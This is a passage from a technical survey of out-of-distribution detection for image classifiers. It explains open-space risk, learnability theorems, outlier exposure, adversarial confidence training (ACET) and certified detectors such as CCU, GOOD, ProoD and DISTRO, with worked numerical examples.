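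With an extra class, that class's logit might be 10 below the lion logit at x = 1 and 10 above it at x = 2. The simplest extrapolation is a straight line, which correctly puts it 30 above at x = 3. But a network won't necessarily follow that line, and Vernekar and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee their result theoretically.

The shell's thickness may also matter. In Lee and colleagues' example, the outliers filled a whole square around the classes, and the uniform target did work far from the data.

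Surrounding an image with outliers takes far more of them than surrounding a point in a plane. A sphere centered on a single 784-pixel image would need more than 10^50 outliers for every direction from the image to lie within 60 degrees of one. A network that learns suitable features may need far fewer, but its success then depends on those features and not on having outliers in every direction.

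### Open-space risk

Researchers in open-set recognition, which studies classifiers that may encounter unknown classes, have tried to measure how much unfamiliar territory a classifier claims. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) defines open space as everything sufficiently far from the known training examples. One way to make this precise, given in *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), is to take a large ball S_o containing all the training examples and remove a small ball of radius r around each of them:

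$$\mathcal{O} = S_o - \bigcup_i B_r(x_i)$$

Open-space risk is the share of the volume assigned to known classes that lies in this open space. A classifier that rejects everything avoids the risk but is useless, so the aim is to minimize a combination of open-space risk and training error.

In the one-dimensional example with r = 0.5, the original classifier labels every point above x = 2 as "lion". Between −10 and 10, this region has a length of 8, of which 7 is open space, so the risk for the lion class alone is 87.5%. Widening the range to −100 to 100 raises the risk to 99.0%. The repaired classifier labels only the points from 2 to 6.75 as "lion", so its risk is 78.9% for both ranges.

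Volume is a poor measure of open-space risk when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose a classifier has one training image with 784 pixels and accepts everything within a distance of 1.1 from it. If r is 1, the ball of radius r around the image contains only (1/1.1)^784, or about 10^−32, of the accepted volume. The open-space risk is therefore almost exactly 100%, even though the classifier accepts nothing far from the training image. Volume also doesn't reflect how often each input occurs or how easily a search could find it.

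*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) adds that the risk from unknown classes is hard to analyse quantitatively because those classes are absent from training. The small balls are also unrealistic for deep networks. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) argues that only a few shallow models become less confident in all directions away from the data. It therefore redefines open space as the inputs that a class accepts with a lower activation than its known training examples, allowing for a margin.

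### When detection is learnable without outliers

A more general question in learning theory is whether enough data would make detection reliable. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied algorithms that train only on real images. They call detection learnable if, as the number of real images grows, some algorithm's average loss approaches the best that its class of functions can achieve. This must happen at the same rate for every permitted combination of real images and outliers.

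If the permitted combinations include all possible ones, detection is not learnable for any class of functions that can make more than one division between accepted and rejected inputs. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input can be real or an outlier. But even without overlap, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable under three conditions:

- For every input, at least one function in the class rejects it.
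- The class has a finite VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which its functions can produce every possible pattern of acceptance and rejection.
- There is no limit on how many inputs a function in the class can accept.

Networks of a fixed size normally meet these conditions if there are infinitely many possible inputs. For fully connected ReLU networks, Fang and colleagues proved that some architecture makes detection learnable in all cases without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They assumed a loss that never penalizes confusing two real classes more than rejecting a real image.

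Digital images satisfy the finiteness condition, but this helps little in practice. An algorithm can succeed on a finite set by accepting only images it has already seen. It never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer real images as its collection grows. For 28 × 28 images, guaranteeing success this way for every possible distribution could require on the order of 10^1,888 examples. Fang and colleagues also showed that, with a single real class, the classifier must be able to represent every possible division of the inputs into accepted and rejected, except perhaps the one that rejects them all, and no practical network is large enough to do this.

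The positive results require stronger assumptions. If inputs are bounded and only finitely many distributions of real images are possible, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of those distributions, a single function is nearly as good as possible on both the real images and every permitted kind of outlier.

Another result assumes that an equal mixture of real images and outliers has a density between 1/b and b throughout a space of finite size, for some fixed b. A region without real images must then contain outliers, so the algorithm can learn where outliers are from the real images alone. The result also requires a class of functions that contains a perfect detector and has a finite Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to multiclass classification. The upper limit on density excludes outliers concentrated at a few points, as fooling images found by a search may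 be.

### Later results on learnability

Fang and colleagues conjectured that out-of-distribution detection is learnable whenever the class of functions has a finite VC dimension and contains a perfect detector. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, using a class of functions that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. A finite sample of real data is consistent with infinitely many positions for the outliers. An algorithm that guards against all of them has to reject too much real data.

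They also proved that if a fraction α of the test inputs are outliers, no algorithm can achieve an expected error below α(1 − α) in every case where the outliers and real inputs don't overlap. With equal numbers of outliers and real inputs, this limit is 25%.

Garov and Chaudhuri then distinguished two kinds of success. An algorithm may need an amount of data that depends on the unknown distribution, or a fixed amount may be enough for every permitted distribution. The answers depend on what is known about the real inputs and outliers:

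| Assumption | Enough data eventually works | A fixed amount works |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not always | Not always |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Yes | Yes, if the real inputs have a known maximum spread |
| No overlap, and one group has a density with a known degree of smoothness | Yes | Yes, if the real inputs have a known maximum spread |
| No overlap, and the real inputs fill a convex region | Not always | Not always |
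| As above, and the real inputs also have a density | Yes | Not always |

If there is a gap, the algorithm can accept everything within τ of a training example without ever accepting an outlier, because all outliers are further away. Two valid 28 × 28 images can be at most √784 = 28 units apart.

No clear gap separates recognizable images from unrecognizable ones. If a handwritten 3 fades gradually into static, each picture is almost identical to the one before, but at some point the 3 becomes unreadable. A clear gap is more realistic for a narrower task, such as telling photographs from digits. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and because the tests may use "average-case" samples.

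### How far training outliers extend a guarantee

Neither of these papers allows outliers in training. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, analysed outlier exposure itself. With n real images and m training outliers, they proved that the following bound holds with high probability:

$$R \le \min_w \left(R_{\text{in}}(w) + \alpha R_{\text{train}}(w)\right) + \alpha L\, W + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

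R is the trained network's expected loss on real images plus α times its expected loss on unseen outliers. The first term on the right is the lowest combined loss that any weights w could achieve on real images and the kinds of outlier used in training. W is the Wasserstein distance between the training outliers and the unseen ones, which is the smallest average distance needed to move one distribution onto the other. L is the fastest rate at which the outlier loss can change with distance.

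For example, if α is 0.5, L is 0.1 and W is 6, the distance adds 0.3 to the bound. Collecting four times as many images of both kinds halves the last two terms but leaves the 0.3 unchanged. If the training outliers were closer to the unseen ones, this term would be smaller.

The bound relies on several assumptions:

- The real images and training outliers are independent samples from fixed distributions.
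- Training finds the weights with the lowest training loss.
- Both losses are bounded and change at a limited rate as the weights change.
- The outlier loss also changes at a limited rate as the input changes.
- The weights stay within a bounded set.

Wang and colleagues consider the assumptions about the losses practical for networks with bounded inputs and weights. But researchers can rarely prove that training has found the best weights for a deep network. The bound can also be too loose to be useful when a network's predictions change sharply, because L is then large.

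The bound applies to the average loss over a distribution of outliers, and one fooling image among millions of ordinary outliers hardly affects that average. The bound could also cover a distribution consisting of only that image, but W would then be the image's average distance from the training outliers, which is likely to be large.

Yao and colleagues used their bound to show why more diverse training outliers should help. They assumed that the training outliers are a subset of the outliers that appear at test time. Adding new classes of outlier to the training set then rules out some detectors that were ideal for the old set but wrong about the new classes, so the bound's term for the shift between training and test outliers cannot increase.

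They illustrated this with three classes of points in a plane. When trained with ten classes of outlier, the network detected some unseen outliers but overfitted to the ones in training. With 1,000 classes, it detected more. The theorem compares only upper limits on the error, so it doesn't show how much each new class will help. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment with CIFAR-10, the benefit of adding classes soon levelled off.

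## Training against the worst negative examples

Bounds on average error give little assurance against an attacker who searches for a single confident mistake. One response, worst-case training, is to run that search during training. For each training outlier, the program searches a neighbourhood of similar images for the one the network classifies with the highest confidence, then trains the network on it.

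### From noise images to boxes around them

Hein and colleagues proposed two methods that differ only in this search. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) is their plain training on smooth noise, which left most of their networks open to a later search. Half of each training batch is noise, and the loss on a noise image z is the logarithm of the confidence:

$$L_{\text{CEDA}}(z) = \max_k\, \log p_k(z)$$

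Like the loss for the uniform target, it is lowest when every class has a probability of 1/K.

Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) replaces z with the most confident image u in a box around it:

$$L_{\text{ACET}}(z) = \max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \max_k\, \log p_k(u)$$

The condition under the first maximum means no pixel value can change by more than ε, the radius of the box. Hein and colleagues set ε to 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range.

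Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a network computes a lion logit of 4x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.1 and a bus logit of 0. The noise image (0.5, 0.5) gets 52.5% for lion. That is close to the minimum of 50%, so CEDA would hardly change the network. An ACET step goes further:

1. Calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the confidence. Here x₁ has to rise and x₂ has to fall.
2. Move each pixel by 0.0075 in that direction, staying inside the box and the valid range.
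3. Repeat 40 times. The image is now (0.8, 0.2), and the confidence is 92.4%.
4. Update the network's weights to lower the confidence at this new image.

CEDA can reach its target by making the two logits equal at the centre of the box. ACET must also shrink the weights of 4 and −4, which make the logits differ as soon as the pixels change.

When the loss is the logarithm of the confidence, its derivative with respect to the largest logit is 1 − p_k, which is close to zero on the very confident images that a search finds. At a confidence of 99.9% with ten classes, the derivative is 0.001, compared with 0.899 for the uniform target. This may be why Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, got better results from ACET when they used the uniform target.

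### What ACET changed on CIFAR-10

Hein and colleagues tested their networks with a longer search of 200 steps. The table gives average confidence.

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Smooth noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Smooth noise after the search | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
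| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

With ACET, the search found almost no inputs near noise that received confident predictions. This did not reduce accuracy, as the error on CIFAR-10 was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for both other networks. ACET also lowered the average confidence from 100% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 photographs that a search had altered to fool the network, although its training had not included such images.

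Confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs did not change. A box around smooth noise contains only more noise, so the training never required low confidence on a photograph of, for example, a kangaroo. House numbers were the exception among the real images, perhaps because a blurred digit looks more like smooth noise.

### Scaled noise after ACET

ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so Hein and colleagues could still bring them to 99.9% confidence by scaling up uniform noise. ACET raised the median scaling factor needed from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, from 28.1 to 49.8 for SVHN, and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10^15 for MNIST, but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

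Even with the pixel values back in the valid range, the SVHN network gave more than 95% confidence to 50.2% of the images, while an ordinary network did so for 99.9% of them. The share was 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and zero for MNIST and CIFAR-100. Multiplying uniform noise by 49.8 pushes about 98% of its values above 1, and these are then set to the maximum. The resulting images are almost white with a few darker specks, quite unlike the smooth noise used in training.

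### When a search misses the worst point

Low confidence after a search can also mean that the search was weak. Worst-case training flattens the network's output around outliers. Where the output is completely flat, the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) showed how misleading this can be. Meinke and colleagues attacked published networks trained with ACET and with ATOM, a related method that selects difficult outliers from a large pool. In the original tests, detection was nearly perfect even when the attacker could change each pixel value by 0.031. Their attack allowed changes of only 0.01 but combined several kinds of search and started from many different points.

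With CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers, the AUROC of ATOM's CIFAR-10 network fell from 93.7% to 14.4%, while that of ACET's CIFAR-10 network fell only from 91.2% to 80.5%. But with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, the AUROC of ACET's CIFAR-100 network fell from 79.8% to 0.2%.

A certificate avoids this problem. It is a proof that the confidence stays below a stated number throughout a region, so no search there can find an input with higher confidence.

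### Radial-basis networks

The radial basis function networks that did so well on Gaussian noise have a simple certificate. Each logit is a sum of contributions from the training images x_l, and every contribution fades with distance:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_l a_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}$$

Far from all the training images, every logit is close to zero and the prediction is nearly even. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is enough. If r is the distance to the nearest training image, every class has a probability within ε of 1/K whenever

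$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

Here A is the largest difference between the weights of any two classes, measured as the sum of |a_{kl} − a_{jl}| over the training images. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every class gets a probability between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of 2.64. Making the weights a hundred times larger increases this distance only to 3.40.

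The certified region is everything beyond that distance, and the network can be trained without negative examples. However, it generalizes poorly. Shifting a photograph of a lion by a few pixels can change many of its pixel values a great deal, which may move it into the region where the network gives all classes nearly equal probability. Hein and colleagues did not train such a network, and called a similar result for ordinary neural networks a very important open problem.

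### A guarantee from two densities

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, solved part of that problem by adding density estimates to a ReLU classifier. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), estimates a density r(x) for real images and a density q(x) for outliers. With equal weight on the two, it builds the ideal prediction for the uniform target into the architecture:

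$$p_k(x) = p(x)\,c_k(x) + \frac{1 - p(x)}{K} \qquad\qquad p(x) = \frac{r(x)}{r(x) + q(x)}$$

where c_k(x) is the classifier's own softmax output.

Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussians, and training keeps the Gaussians for outliers at least twice as wide as those for real images. Wider Gaussians fall off more slowly, so the outlier density q eventually exceeds the real-image density r in every direction. For example, suppose the input is a single number x, r is proportional to e^(−x²/2), q is proportional to ½e^(−x²/8), and the classifier is completely certain of "lion" everywhere. With three classes, the final confidence is 77.8% at x = 0, 53.9% at x = 2 and 33.7% at x = 4.

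Meinke and Hein proved that the confidence is close to 1/K beyond an explicit distance from the training data. They also bounded the confidence within a ball of radius R around any chosen image. Compared with the chosen image, an image in the ball can be at most R closer to the centre of each real bell and at most R further from the centre of each outlier bell. These limits give the largest possible r and the smallest possible q, which are put into the formula to get the bound.

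For each of 200 images of uniform noise, they found the largest ball around the image in which CCU provably gives no class a probability above 1.1/K, or 11% with ten classes. None of the balls contained a training or test image. They then searched these balls for images on which other networks were more confident than on the median real image.

| Classifier | Outlier exposure | ACET trained around photographs | ACET trained around uniform noise |
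|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 100% | 3.0% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.0% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 3.5% | 96.5% |

The figures are the share of searches that succeeded. The shape of the search region explains the surprising last column. Those networks had trained against searches around exactly this kind of noise, but within boxes. CCU's balls are stretched into a different shape because its distance measure follows the variation among real images, and Meinke and Hein found little overlap between the two regions.

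CCU was slightly less accurate than ordinary training, with an error of 5.8% compared with 5.6% on CIFAR-10, and 25.9% compared with 23.3% on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers, the CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 94.2%, just below the 95.3% of outlier exposure. The network also gave 5.3% of CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 11%, so low confidence did not always mean that an image was an outlier.

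CCU's guarantee is much weaker for boxes than for balls. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, even around uniform noise, its bound was higher than the confidence on any real test image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a ball must be large to contain even a small box. The corners of a box with radius 0.01 are 0.55 from its centre, and CCU's distance measure can increase this further.

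### Interval bounds around outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore developed GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), which certifies boxes around outliers directly. It uses interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network.

Suppose the pixels x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2 may each change by up to 0.1. One hidden ReLU unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, and its output is the lion logit. Another computes x₁ + x₂, and its output is the bus logit. The lion logit then lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and the bus logit between 0.5 and 0.9. The lion logit can exceed the bus logit by at most 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, so the probability of lion is at most 64.6%.

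The true maximum lead is 0.4, which gives a confidence of 59.9%. The lion logit reaches 1.1 only if x₁ is 0.6, and the bus logit falls to 0.5 only if x₁ is 0.4, so both cannot happen at once. The bound is therefore correct but loose, and it gets looser with each layer, so GOOD needs fairly shallow networks.

For each training outlier, GOOD finds u, the largest upper bound on the gap between any two logits, and minimizes

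$$\log\left(1 + \frac{u^2}{2}\right)$$

The logarithm limits the loss when u is enormous, as it can be early in training. A bound of 1,000 gives a loss of only 13.1. Even so, Bitterwolf and colleagues had to enlarge the boxes gradually to keep training stable. The final radii were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, where the permitted changes are hardly visible.

They measured the result with a guaranteed AUROC, which compares the confidence on a real image with the upper bound on confidence anywhere in the box around an outlier. On house numbers, GOOD nearly solved the problem. With CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, the ordinary AUROC was 99.7% and the guaranteed one was 98.1%. The network also classified 96.3% of house numbers correctly, slightly more than an ordinary network did.

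For MNIST, the guaranteed AUROC was 99.4% on grey photographs but only 3.3% on handwritten letters, although the ordinary AUROC on letters was 99.0%. Some letters are already indistinguishable from digits, and changes of 0.3 per pixel probably make many more of them ambiguous.

On CIFAR-10, the guarantee made ordinary detection worse. The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which still contained objects from CIFAR-10's classes after filtering. Forcing low confidence around all of them also lowered confidence on real photographs, and the ordinary AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs was 70.0%, compared with 92.4% for outlier exposure. Applying the bound to only the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch raised this to 85.6%, but the guaranteed AUROC fell from 54.2% to 42.3%. Accuracy was about 90%, no worse than that of an ordinary network of the same design, but deeper networks reach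 95%.

### A small certified network beside the classifier

Meinke and colleagues removed most of this cost with ProoD. It uses the same formula as CCU, but p(x) comes from a small separate network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is real. Because c_k(x) can never exceed 1, an upper limit p̄ on the discriminator's output throughout a box limits the final confidence:

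$$\text{confidence} \le \frac{1}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\bar{p}$$

With ten classes and p̄ = 5%, the final confidence is at most 14.5%, even if the classifier gives one class a probability of 100%. The classifier can have any design, because only the five-layer discriminator has to be simple enough for interval bounds.

The discriminator trains first, with interval bounds on the outliers, and then stays fixed while the classifier trains with outlier exposure on the combined output. The first stage treats worst-case outliers as half of all inputs, so the discriminator underestimates the probability that real images are real. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant to its logit. For CIFAR-10 the constant was 3, which multiplies the odds that an image is real by 20. A p̄ of 5% then becomes 51%, and the limit on confidence rises from 14.5% to 56%. This keeps confidence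 high on real images but weakens the guarantee.

ProoD's confidence also doesn't keep growing far from the data. The activations of the discriminator's last hidden units cannot be negative, and all their output weights are negative. Along any ray where at least one of these units keeps growing, p(x) therefore falls to zero and the predicted class probabilities become equal. Meinke and colleagues searched 100 times for a direction in which this fails and found none.

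They retrained the competing methods with OpenImages photographs as outliers. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 classifiers, with house numbers as the unseen outliers and boxes of radius 0.01.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC after a search | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
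| GOOD (easiest 80%) | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD matched outlier exposure in accuracy and in ordinary outlier detection. Its last two figures are nearly equal, so a better search or a tighter proof would change them little. GOOD held up better against the searches that were actually run, but its accuracy was much lower.

The guarantee is modest. An AUROC of 53.3% is about what guessing achieves, and on smooth noise the guaranteed figure was 38.2%. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, the guaranteed AUROC ranged from 9.0% to 22.5%. The highest guarantees, 57.5% against flowers and 67.4% against aircraft, came from larger photographs of nine groups of ImageNet animals.

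ProoD guarantees little at a fixed threshold. Its guaranteed FPR95, here the share of outliers that might be accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of real images, was between 99.9% and 100% in all these tests. This can happen even when the guaranteed AUROC is high. Suppose 94% of real images have a confidence of 99% and the rest 50%, and the limit for every outlier is 56%. The guaranteed AUROC is 94%, but accepting 95% of real images requires a threshold of 50% or lower, which would also accept every outlier whose confidence reached its limit.

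### Certificates from random noise

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, added a certificate that works with any classifier. They average its predictions over many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Averaging limits how fast the prediction can change as the image changes. If the averaged confidence is p, and p is above one half, then

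$$\text{confidence} \le p + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

for every image within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With p = 60% and σ = 0.12, the averaged confidence cannot exceed 80% within a distance of 0.03. Once p passes about 66%, the limit is above 100% and rules nothing out. The certificate applies only to the averaged classifier, and estimating p took 10,000 noisy copies per image.

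The full system, DISTRO, keeps ProoD's classifier and discriminator and puts a denoising model in front of the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC after a search within boxes rose from 64.2% to 83.2%, with no loss of accuracy. The guaranteed AUROC for boxes stayed at 59.5%, and the guaranteed FPR95 stayed at 100%.

Franco and colleagues also report a guaranteed AUROC of 89.0% for the new certificate, but two scoring choices make this guarantee weaker than it appears. They gave a score of zero to every image with p at or below one half, so an outlier without a certificate counts as safely rejected. They also used upper limits for both real images and outliers, whereas a worst-case comparison would use them only for outliers.

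### How much of the coverage argument a certificate answers

A search can't always reach images that training didn't constrain, because a certificate covers every image in its region. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.01 allows up to five brightness levels per value, so one region can contain about 10^2,147 images. No program could check them one by one, but interval bounds cover them all in little more time than an ordinary prediction.

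However, there are about 10^7,398 possible images of this size. GOOD had 50 million training outliers, and even perfect certificates around all of them would cover less than one image in 10^5,000. For the rest, a designer has to hope that low limits generalize to the boxes around new outliers. They often did in these experiments, but like any other test on unseen outliers, this gives only statistical evidence about the particular collections tested.

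The architectures of radial-basis networks, CCU and ProoD guarantee low confidence far from the data, so the finite number of training images does not weaken the guarantee there. But many meaningless images are not far away. If two photographs have values of 0.2 and 0.8 at some pixel, each differs from mid-grey by 0.3 and from the other by 0.6. A plain grey frame can therefore be closer to both photographs than they are to each other, and a network that gives low confidence to everything at that distance would also reject many real photographs.

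A certificate can only cover a region that has a mathematical description, such as a box, a ball or everything beyond a certain distance, and nobody has such a description of the images that people find unrecognizable. The designer has to choose the centre of each box, and the proof is just as valid around a photograph of a lion, where low confidence would be a mistake. An evolutionary search for fooling images is not confined to the chosen boxes, because it can start from any pattern and change it without limit.
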